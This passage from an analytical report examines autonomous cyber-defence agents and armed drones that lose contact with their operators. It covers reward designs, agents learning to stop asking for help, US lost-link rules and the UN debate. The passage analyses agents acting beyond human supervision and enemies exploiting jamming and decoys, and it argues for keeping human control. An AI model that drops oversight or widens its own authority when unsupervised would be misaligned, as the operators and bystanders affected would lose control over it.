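Another approach is to reward the agent for asking for help, whether or not anyone answers. Kott and colleagues describe a design for a simple agent that manages decoy servers and sends a "cry for help" when it needs other agents or people to step in. Part of its reward is the number of justified cries divided by the number of false alarms. A cry counts as justified if it responds to a real attack, so jamming would not lower the reward.

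However, an agent can raise this ratio by asking only when it is nearly certain, which is when it least needs help. An agent with 90 justified cries and 20 false alarms scores 4.5, while one with 9 justified cries and 1 false alarm scores 9. A small penalty for each false alarm and a larger one for each missed attack would avoid this, but someone would still have to determine afterwards which attacks were real.

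Designers can also train the agent in simulation on links that fail and recover in many different ways, so that it can learn that outages end. Suppose outages last an hour on average and end at random, and 90% of requests get an answer when the link is up. With V at 10 and c at 1, asking again becomes worthwhile about seven minutes after the agent finds the link down, even if nothing has arrived since then. Learning that outages end removes the trap in the original model, where the agent treats r as fixed.

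The training requires a simulator with realistic outages and a person, or a good substitute, to answer the requests. It prepares the agent only for the kinds of outage its designers thought of. If the enemy jammed the link for eight hours, the same agent would send about 70 useless requests.

### When should the agent learn?

Designers can also restrict when learning takes place. Kott and colleagues give three options for learning during a mission:

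| Option | What the agent does during the mission | Can it learn to stop asking? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Relies on information loaded beforehand | Not during the mission | Cannot adapt to new malware |
| Learning for reports only | Gathers information on attacks without changing its behaviour | Not during the mission, though later training on its records could teach it to | Cannot adapt, and uses computing power and storage |
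| Full learning | Changes its knowledge, goals and policies as it goes | Yes | Tests before the mission may no longer describe how it behaves |

They listed whether to learn "on the fly" or in the back office as an open research question. They expect enemy malware to change quickly, which favours learning during the mission. But they also note that training produces a different agent, which people need new ways to certify. Nobody can recertify an agent during an outage.

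The safest default for the supply vehicle seems to be learning for reports only. An outage of a few hours leaves little time to learn anything useful about new malware, but the vehicle could lose the habit of asking in 45 minutes. The balance is different for an agent that must work alone for months, since malware could change a good deal in that time.

Freezing the agent during a mission does not help if it learns the same lesson afterwards. De Lucia and colleagues intended other agents to learn from the records in their central repository. Suppose the repository holds 1,000 requests, mostly from jammed vehicles, and only 80 were answered. The average r is 0.08, so every agent trained on that average would stop asking, including those with good links. The records need to show the state of the link at each request, as far as anyone can establish it.

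A language model whose parameters stay fixed could have a similar problem if it keeps written notes during a mission. A note that headquarters does not reply might make the model less likely to ask until someone deletes the note.

The agent could also be partly frozen, so that it keeps learning to detect malware but its rules for asking for help stay fixed. Even then, it may ask less often if those rules depend on its confidence and its detector becomes more confident. To find out whether that confidence is justified, people could test the agent in simulation before and after a mission, using the same 50 difficult cases and a working link. If it asked for help in 40 cases before the mission and only 10 afterwards, they could check how it handled the 30 it no longer asked about. If it got most of those right, it has become more capable, but if it got many wrong, they should restore the earlier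 version.

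## What happens when an armed drone loses its operator, and what do the rules allow?

An armed drone that can't reach its operator may kill the wrong people, a more serious error than a computer-defense agent deleting the wrong program. Governments have also written stricter rules for armed drones. What those rules allow depends largely on what the operator did before the link failed, especially whether the operator had already chosen a target.

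### What jamming does to drones in Ukraine

Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These drones generally need a continuous link to a person who flies them, identifies the target and fires. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course.

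A drone that loses its operator usually fails rather than attacking the wrong target, though it can still hurt someone where it comes down. The failure also wastes a team's work. CSIS counts three to six people involved in a single hit by a small camera-guided drone, including a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack.

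Long-range attack drones depend less on a link to an operator. Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's count. These drones mostly fly to coordinates that people enter before launch, so jamming an operator's signal does not stop them. A person chose the destination, but hours may pass before the drone arrives, and usually nobody can call it back.

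Armies are also adding software that does part of the operator's job. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine, but it doesn't give a hit rate for drones with these functions or estimate how many drones have them. The 80% figure can't be used instead, because it covers all drone missions, including those that people control throughout. A hit rate also wouldn't show whether a drone attacked the right targets, since a drone that destroyed nine of the ten vehicles it attacked would have a 90% hit rate even if all ten were ambulances.

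### Finishing an attack or choosing a target

Suppose an operator marks a truck on the screen and orders an attack, but the link fails when the drone is 500 metres away. At 25 metres a second, the drone needs another 20 seconds to reach the truck. If its software keeps the truck in view and steers toward it, the drone finishes an attack on a target that a person chose.

For years, some weapons have been able to keep pursuing a target after losing contact with their operator. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles over an area and then flies into its target, could do this once a target had been selected, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Operators still flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

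During those 20 seconds, the operator cannot cancel the attack. The truck may pull up beside a bus, or its crew may surrender. The software may also lose the truck behind a building and start tracking a similar one on the other side. All of these become more likely the longer the drone is out of contact, so a limit of 20 seconds is much safer than one of 20 minutes.

Suppose the link fails before the operator has marked a target, and the drone looks for a military truck by itself. The area contains 5 military trucks and 95 civilian ones. The software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military. On average it will pick out 4.5 military trucks and 4.75 civilian trucks, so about half of its targets will be civilian, even though the software seems accurate.

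People can reduce this risk by limiting the drone's search to an area marked on a map. If that area contains the same 5 military trucks but only 5 civilian ones, about 5% of the drone's targets will be civilian. This estimate holds only if the people who marked the area knew who was inside it and nobody drives in later. Within the area, the drone still chooses which trucks to attack, without a person approving each one.

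Some attacks fall between the two. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks, because a commander chose the formation as the target, not each tank separately. At 30 km/h, each tank could be up to 10 km from where the aircraft saw it, so the search area could cover more than 300 square kilometres. Other tanks may be in that area too, and the drones would need a way to tell which ones had belonged to the formation.

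### Spiderweb, the V2U and the Kargu-2

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small four-rotor drones. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets through their cameras, and detonate on impact.

This seems closer to finishing an attack than to choosing a target, although a drone that prioritises targets within a group makes part of that choice. The operators' choices were also unusually likely to remain valid, because parked aircraft seldom move within a few minutes and few civilian objects on a military airfield look like military aircraft. The operation is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would perform against vehicles on a busy road.

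Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that chooses its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

It is uncertain how far the V2U does this. CSIS writes that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same study it writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means less than complete independence from launch to impact. The public description also comes largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. By examining a captured drone, Ukrainian specialists can learn what its software can do, but not whether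 a person chose the target in a particular attack.

The oldest disputed case is from Libya's civil war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use there of autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. Forces on the Libyan government's side used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, apparently without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but STM disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

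If the drone had no connection when it attacked, it may have chosen the target itself, or an operator may have selected the convoy before the link was lost. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know whether and when an operator selected the target. The drone's own records might be the only evidence, and they may not survive because the drone normally destroys itself when it attacks.

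A drone can also be used with less autonomy than it is capable of. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on what its owner lets it do.

If the requirement for operator approval is only a setting or a standing order, an army under pressure and facing jammed links can drop it overnight without changing the drone.

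### Drones on a cable

Russian and Ukrainian forces also fly drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The video and the operator's commands travel through the glass as light, so radio jamming has no effect on them. The drone doesn't need to transmit by radio, which makes it and its operator harder to locate. Even over 20 km of cable, the signal takes about a ten-thousandth of a second each way, and the operator can watch the target and cancel the attack until the last moment.

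The cable keeps a human in the loop in the conditions that people often cite as a reason to remove one. But it works only for certain missions. The drone can't fly further than the length of its cable, so nobody could have flown a cabled drone from Ukraine to the airfields that Spiderweb attacked. A longer cable also weighs more, which leaves less capacity for batteries and payload. The cable can catch on trees or buildings, a vehicle can cut it, and it restricts how the drone can turn and double back.

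A cable also saves no labour, since each drone still needs its own pilot. If the cable breaks, the drone loses its operator just as it would if its signal were jammed, so its designers still have to choose a fallback.

### The American rules

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, describes the 2023 version as the first major update (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

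The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | What the weapon does once activated | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected | Ordinary procedures |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets, while an operator can step in and stop it | Ordinary procedures for certain defensive uses against equipment, otherwise senior review |
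| Autonomous | Selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | Senior review, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attacks |

Formally, operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, but the department defines them separately and gives them their own approval rules. A "specific target group" has to be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. All tanks of a certain model do not count as a specific target group, so a drone told to destroy any tank of that model it finds would be autonomous.

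The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which have no link to an operator after launch and start looking for the target only when they are near it. They qualify if the people firing them follow procedures that make it likely only the selected targets will be in view when the search begins. The line between the categories therefore depends on who selects the target, not on whether the link is working.

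Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in a senior review before formal development and again before its first operational use. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The reviewers check, among other things, that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, though any correction would come too late for a weapon already in the air and out of contact.

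All three categories must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human action, and sets out a procedure for approving them. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. A defense official said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That statement makes sense only if activating a weapon counts as being in the loop, a definition that would cover nearly every weapon.

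### What became of the lost-link rule

The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

In the truck example, this rule lets the drone finish its attack on the marked truck but forbids it to look for another. The rule also applies when the link is degraded but not lost. If an operator could still see the drone's video but not send commands, the drone would not be allowed to start selecting targets itself.

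The rule was a condition for ordinary approval, but after a senior review the department could still approve a weapon that did not meet the conditions.

The 2023 directive has no such sentence. It mentions failing links only in its glossary, which lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of a "failure". Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

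Most of the old rule still follows from the definitions. A drone has an autonomous mode if it begins choosing its own targets when an enemy jams it. For approval purposes, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. This drone would therefore normally need a senior review, even though a human controls it whenever the link works.

The 2012 and 2023 versions differ most in how they treat accidents. Suppose a drone loses its link and its tracking software drifts from the marked truck to another one. The drone remains semi-autonomous under the 2023 definitions because nobody intended it to choose a target. The 2012 version required its designers to ensure that it would not do this after losing contact, while the 2023 version requires them to keep the risk to a level the department considers acceptable.

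The new version also makes supervision more dependent on the communications link. Under the 2012 version, supervised weapons could get ordinary approval only for defending crewed bases and vehicles, where people were usually nearby. The 2023 version extended this to defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and to weapons located away from the base they protect. The supervisors of these weapons may be far away, connected only by radio.

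By definition, the supervisor must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even after a failure. A strict reading would require the weapon to stop choosing new targets when its only link goes down, since nobody could then stop it. The 2023 text doesn't state this explicitly, and a reader could argue that the weapon met the definition because its designers had provided a means of control. The NATO group's provision for its cyber-defence agent left a similar gap.

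### Stopping when the limits run out

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense policy also cover a weapon that cannot finish an attack as its operator intended. The 2012 version required the weapon to complete an attack within the intended time. If it could not, it had to end the attack or "seek" more input from a human operator before continuing. The 2023 version also requires the weapon to stay within the intended geographic area and other constraints, and otherwise to end the attack or "obtain" that input before continuing.

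The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the link is jammed. Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack a chosen convoy inside a marked area until 14:30, and at 14:31 the drone is still searching for the convoy with no link. It can send a request for operator input but cannot receive a reply. A lawyer might argue that the request alone satisfied the 2012 wording. Under the 2023 wording, the drone has to end the attack.

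This is the reverse of the AICA procedure, under which the agent decides if no human responds. But the duty applies only when the weapon cannot stay within its limits. At 14:10, inside the area, the same drone is allowed to attack the chosen convoy without a communications link.

The limits therefore provide most of the human control during an outage. If the commander had allowed six hours and 1,000 square kilometres, the drone could follow the rule and still attack long after the commander's information had become outdated.

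The 2023 text also slightly weakens the assurance behind these requirements. In 2012, testing and training were supposed to "ensure" that weapons met them. Now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons do. The new wording is probably more realistic, since no amount of testing can rule out every failure, but it leaves more to the judgement of the people who approve the weapon.

### Why the directive does not cover a cyber-defence agent

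Neither version of the directive applies to autonomous cyber capabilities, so an American agent like AICA would not be required to stop or obtain input. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the uncrewed supply vehicle that the agent defends.

Separate rules make some sense because software that quarantines a program does not usually injure anyone. But an agent that shuts down the steering computer of a fast-moving vehicle could kill more people than a small drone could.

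The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives wire-guided munitions as an example. A drone that a pilot flies into its target over a fibre-optic cable seems to fit this exclusion. If the designers added software that chose a target after the cable broke, the drone would no longer be purely hand-guided, and the exclusion would be much harder to claim.

CSIS proposes broadening the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or in the command system that directs many munitions. A drone that cannot choose targets itself could then be part of an autonomous weapon if software at headquarters chose them. The broader definition would also cover a case that lost-link rules miss, in which the link works but the orders come from a machine.

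### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego soon wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied personnel from harm caused by a hurried rewrite.

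As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for a revision, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new version would restore the 2012 lost-link rule, keep the 2023 wording or loosen it.

The memorandum aims to speed up the military's use of AI, but it also requires that AI systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". People can do neither while a drone's link is jammed. The memorandum does not mention lost links, so the Pentagon could either set tighter limits for drones that may lose contact or require controllability only while the link is up.

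It does require that companies be unable to disable or change an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. A manufacturer therefore could not act as an independent check on a drone, even when the communications link is working.

Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require:

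- supervision by human operators and a way for them to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central collection of reports on failures and near misses

For a remotely operated drone, the first three require a link, so the draft raises the same question as the directive about what happens without one. The last two could be more useful for drones that lose contact, since investigators could compare what many drones did afterward. If a drone destroys itself on impact, the record would have to reach someone before the link failed, or cover only the software and orders the drone carried at launch.

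The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the Pentagon is already reorganising to do so. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 gives the new command until 1 October 2027 to reach its first operational stage. The command may therefore start work before the public knows which rules will apply to its drones.

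### The international debate

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. By March 2026 its draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint.

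That phrase goes further than the American one by adding control to judgement. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the target, area and time limit. Control could mean the same thing, or it could mean being able to stop the weapon after launch, which requires a communications link. Because the control only has to be "context appropriate", a state could argue that control before launch is enough under heavy jamming.

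Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention. Jamming would prevent this supervision but leave the limits on area and duration working. A state that accepted all of these recommendations would have to keep such weapons out of places where it expected to lose contact, or make them stop when contact was lost.

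Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revised American directive had similar shortcomings to the 2012 version. It noted that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but also defined an operator as a person, so the change made little practical difference. The organisation campaigns for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force. Under a strict reading of that standard, a drone that chose its own target after losing its link would be illegal, however well it had performed in tests.

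Support for negotiating a treaty is broad. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asks CCW members to work towards completing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", so states could support it without committing themselves to a treaty.

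Fewer states were ready to go further and negotiate on the basis of the draft. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), their number rose from just over 40 at the start of the experts' March 2026 session to more than 70 by the end of the week, including a group of African states.

The main military powers are less willing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia voted against a related 2025 resolution on military AI, which the American delegation said risked starting down a path toward global governance. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* describes how Russia held up the rules of procedure for more than a day at a 2023 CCW meeting. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that more than a hundred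 others want.

The experts nevertheless adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons and has the support of 128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners complained that leading countries were still delaying. During the United Nations session, Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, called the elements "a solid basis" for further work.

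The agreement is not a treaty and did not start negotiations on one. The decision on whether to start them fell to the CCW's review conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists for 16–20 November 2026 in Geneva. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states to use the conference to approve negotiations on a binding protocol. If states approved them, they would still have to negotiate the protocol and then ratify it. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had called for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but in March the experts' chair already expected states to miss that deadline.

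## Does losing contact force the agent to decide for itself?

Losing contact only prevents people from giving the agent a new order. It may still have an earlier one, which could be to do nothing. Kott and colleagues nevertheless reasoned that their cyber-defence agent has to plan and act alone because people often cannot control it. The rules for armed drones, by contrast, mostly restrict what a weapon may do without its operator.

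The group's 2019 wording partly allows for this. The group concluded that the agent "should be able to" plan and carry out most or all of its actions autonomously. Designers could give an agent the ability to delete programs and still forbid it to use that ability while the radio is down. A few paragraphs earlier, though, the group made the stronger claim that the agent "will have to" work mostly without human guidance, which lost contact alone does not support.

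### The missing premises

To conclude that the agent must decide, four more things have to be true:

1. Doing nothing would be worse than the agent's likely mistakes.
2. People could not have given it an adequate instruction earlier.
3. Nobody on the spot can act.
4. The mission is worth running even if contact fails.

Kott and colleagues support the first premise by describing the damage that malware does when nothing opposes it, but the comparison also requires knowing how often the agent would be wrong, and how badly. Sometimes inaction is better even when an enemy is present. In the Prague workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner imagine military robots guarding a resource while an adversary probes the area. If the robots don't respond, they keep their location secret.

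The group's best argument for the second premise is that enemy malware changes quickly, so last month's instructions may not fit it. But some responses, such as disconnecting an infected computer from the radio, work against many kinds of malware, and an analyst can authorise them in camp.

Armies also give soldiers whose next task they cannot foresee a *commander's intent*, a statement of what the commander wants to achieve. Soldiers use it to set themselves new tasks when they are out of contact. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, proposes it as a model for uncrewed systems with vulnerable control links. From an intent such as "deliver the ammunition by 18:00", the vehicle's agent could infer that steering matters more than the maintenance log, but not whether a particular program is malware. The agent would still have a decision to make, though a narrower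 one.

For the third premise, Kott and colleagues argue that soldiers aboard lack the skill or time for cyber defence. But soldiers don't need to be able to perform cyber defence to help with the decision. A driver who can't analyse malware may still know whether the vehicle can operate without navigation for ten minutes, and may be able to unplug a computer. The premise is much easier to defend for a vehicle with no crew.

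The fourth is easy to overlook because the mission has usually started by the time anyone discusses the agent. A reconnaissance drone that can navigate under jamming but can't transmit what it observes could still bring its recordings home, so iHLS's *Robotic Battlefield* goes too far in calling it "at best, a liability". But if the drone's job is to warn troops of an attack in the next ten minutes, autonomy can't make up for the missing link, and the commander would do better to send something else.

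If any of the four premises is false, people have an alternative, such as telling the agent to wait or cancelling the mission. Even if all four are true for one decision, they may not be true for another. For example, if malware is about to disable the steering, the agent may be justified in isolating a computer at once, but the decision to erase that computer can wait.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

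Kott and colleagues say that remote control is often impossible because of "the difficulties of communicating". That phrase covers three situations with different remedies.

In the simplest case, there is *no channel*. For example, a jammer might block the radio in both directions, so nothing the controller sends at that moment will reach the agent. People can only prepare for this beforehand, or restore the channel with a relay or a cable.

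A channel can also be *too slow*, so that messages get through but the reply arrives after the harm. People can gain time for the reply by making the machine stop, or by letting it isolate a suspect program while it waits. More transmitter power would not help a controller on Earth stop a rover on Mars any sooner.

As Breaking Defense points out, a computer can't just text its operator a yes-or-no question, because the operator needs information to base the answer on. Sending a 200-kilobyte picture over the jam-resistant link in the earlier example would take about 27 minutes.

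Finally, a channel can be *too risky to use*. A vehicle under radio silence has a working transmitter and an order not to use it, although Kott and colleagues list radio silence beside jamming as a reason why communications may be impossible. People can weigh the risk of transmitting against the value of an answer. If a transmission has a 5% chance of leading to the loss of a vehicle worth 1,000 units, the expected loss from asking a question is 50 units, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer would save more than that. Before the vehicle leaves, a commander can therefore list the questions that justify breaking silence.

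Oversight also requires human attention. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey of the American Society for AI writes that approving every attack requires a link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. He argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The first two depend on having a fast enough channel, while the third depends partly on staffing. An army that gives one operator 40 drones has made supervision impossible by choice, and could fix this by flying fewer drones or training more operators.

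### Four cases

The premises give different results for different machines.

| | Malware on an uncrewed vehicle | Rover that can safely stop | Aircraft that cannot stop in the air | Strike drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why remote control fails | No channel, or too slow | Too slow | No channel | No channel |
| Is doing nothing worse than a likely mistake? | Yes if the malware needs seconds, often not if it needs hours | Rarely | Yes, it would crash | Rarely, since the usual result is a missed target |
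| Could people have given an adequate instruction earlier? | Yes for isolating and restoring computers, only partly for unfamiliar attacks | Yes: stop and wait | Mostly: a route and a place to land | Yes for a target they chose, often not for a new one |
| Can anyone on the spot act? | No | No | No | Nobody aboard, though troops nearby might |
| Is the mission worth running without contact? | Depends on the cargo | Yes | Depends on whether it can finish its task alone | Depends on the target and who is near it |
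| Must the agent decide? | Yes, on urgent containment | No, though it saves time | Yes on how to stay in the air, seldom on where to go | Almost never on whom to attack |

The argument that losing contact forces the agent to decide for itself is strongest when malware can disable an uncrewed vehicle's steering within seconds. Waiting is dangerous, nobody is aboard to intervene, and people can't specify in advance which program will be hostile. The agent therefore has to judge the evidence itself, even if people have already chosen how it should respond.

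Losing contact does not force a rover to decide for itself, because it can stop and wait. Rovers still drive themselves most of the time. If Perseverance stopped for approval every 2 metres, a 200-metre drive would need 100 approvals, and with Mars at its farthest, the signals alone would take 75 hours. Engineers have a good reason to let the rover steer, since it gets more done that way, but they could take the decision back if they accepted a slower mission.

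When an aircraft loses its link, software must keep adjusting the controls or the aircraft will fall. The software can follow the planned route without choosing a destination. It has to make a choice when something invalidates the plan, such as a thunderstorm across the only route home. It must then either fly into the storm or leave the path that air traffic controllers expect. People can make such cases rarer by loading a second route, but they can't eliminate them.

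A strike drone can nearly always refrain from attacking. It may lose a target or crash in a field, and its own side may suffer for the missed chance, but that is usually better than killing the wrong people. Lawfare describes an exception in which an autonomous weapon is sent to hunt mobile launchers with nuclear missiles, and millions of lives are at stake. Doing nothing could then be far worse than making a mistake. But this exception depends on a person being able to judge easily, before launch, that the military need outweighs the harm to bystanders, so a person still makes part of the decision and leaves only the search for the launchers to the machine.

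There is also a strong case for autonomy in weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly even when contact is unbroken. On warships with the American Aegis air-defence system, the crew is on the same ship as the computer, but the commander does not approve every interception, according to the Lieber Institute. The commander instead selects in advance how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat.

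### The designers' reply

Kott and colleagues could answer that the first premise is usually true in war. They admit that the agent may "break" a friendly computer, but want commanders to weigh that risk against the death or destruction the enemy causes if the agent does not act.

This is their best argument, because a crew whose weapons stop working under fire may die.

The strength of this reply depends on how common attacks are. In an invented example of 1,000 missions, malware attacks 20 vehicles and would destroy them all if unopposed. The agent saves 12. The other 980 missions have no malware, but in 1% of them a false alarm leads the agent to disable something essential, which destroys the vehicle. The agent therefore loses about 10 vehicles to false alarms and saves about 2 on balance. If that rate is 2%, it destroys about 20 vehicles while saving 12.

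With attacks on 200 missions instead of 20 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the same agent would save 120 vehicles and lose 8 to false alarms. An agent could therefore be worth using against an enemy who attacks constantly but do net harm in a sector with few attacks. Kott and colleagues start from a vehicle with a confirmed or suspected infection, which makes acting look better than it would across all missions. The suspected infections also include every false alarm.

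The reply also compares only acting and not acting, leaving out measures in between, such as isolating a program. The danger of doing nothing is a reason to let the agent do something, but it doesn't justify the most destructive action available.

Commanders can also do this weighing before the mission, when they set the agent's advance authority. If they decide that the agent may shut down the radio but not the steering, they have already made a decision that, on this argument, seemed to fall to the agent.

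### Doubts at the Prague workshop

Workshop contributors Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar questioned the fourth premise. They thought it debatable whether autonomous agents are worth their training and certification costs in systems with unreliable links. They expected agents in fixed buildings to have the fewest limitations, since these have power, computing capacity and a steady connection. Vehicles, soldiers and missiles have less of all three, so good agents are hardest to build where people most want them to work alone.

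Thomas and Drašar also warned that agents would bring new classes of errors into critical systems. One of their remedies is to run three different implementations of the agent and follow the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time and they fail independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Deception could defeat this, because a false sensor reading that causes an error in one implementation may cause the same error in all three.

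A vehicle without a sophisticated agent can still have some defence. Thomas and Drašar place preprogrammed agents, which respond to specified events with preset actions, at the simple end of their scale. Such an agent would miss novel attacks, but people could examine all of its rules before the mission. It might be enough for a cheap vehicle with a replaceable cargo.

Blowers, Harney and Wehner held that an agent's power must not exceed the need for it. They measured need by the value of the mission and weighed it against the harm the agent could do. For an agent on a remote device, they would ask whether the device is a weapon, a communications relay or a radar station, whether misuse or neglect could make it dangerous, and whether that danger outweighs the need.

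Jamming changes none of these answers. A mission that doesn't require the agent to alter software on other vehicles while the radio works doesn't require it to do so when the radio fails. Under this rule, lost contact could let the agent make more decisions within its existing reach, but would not be a reason to extend that reach. Blowers and colleagues also thought that the most important restriction might be on deploying agents before people fully understand what harm they can do.

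Benjamin Blakely and Paul Théron offered a more gradual procedure than the AICA rule for unanswered questions. Their agent first looks for a known pattern, then tries to learn from current data. If neither gives an acceptable decision, it asks a human operator, unless it has no link or too little time. It then works out the likely results of its options a few moves ahead. If that also fails, it follows instructions people loaded beforehand, which might be to take no action, return home or shut down. A separate review step checks every proposed decision.

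When an agent with this design loses contact, it loses one source of advice, but its final decision still follows an instruction that people gave. The design's weakness is that the agent consults a person only after trying its own methods. If it is confidently wrong and its review step doesn't catch the error, the agent never asks the person.

### What the enemy gains from either rule

An enemy who knows how the agent behaves when it loses contact can trigger that behavior by jamming the link. Jamming disables the agent if it is designed to stop when contact is lost, and leaves it unsupervised if it is allowed to decide for itself.

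The second result can be harmful even when the agent is competent, because the enemy also chooses when to jam and what the agent sees at that moment. The table gives invented values for the damage an agent prevents. A supervised agent prevents 80 units. The decoy is false evidence that the steering software is malware.

| Rule during silence | Ordinary attack | Attack with a decoy | Most the enemy gains by jamming |
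|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Decide freely | 60 | −40 | 120 |
| Take only measures that people approved earlier | 45 | 30 | 50 |

The free agent does best against an ordinary attack, but worst once the enemy can use a decoy, because the decoy tricks it into shutting down the steering. The agent with limited authority gives the enemy the least reason to jam. The ranking could change if the agent were harder to deceive, so designers need to test how easily an enemy can deceive it as well as how well it performs on average.

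Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a weapon should keep a useful minimum of functions when its link or sensors fail. It might lose permission to attack but go on navigating, tracking a target, relaying data or returning to a set area. One objection to such restrictions is that the enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that leaving the weapon with full authority doesn't defeat the jamming and "converts uncertainty into permission".

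If a single clean reading restores permission, an enemy can also pause its interference briefly to make the weapon act when the enemy chooses. Permission can also return by chance. If a corrupted sensor produces a clean reading 1 time in 20, a weapon that needs only one will regain permission within 30 readings 79% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a weapon that needs three in a row.

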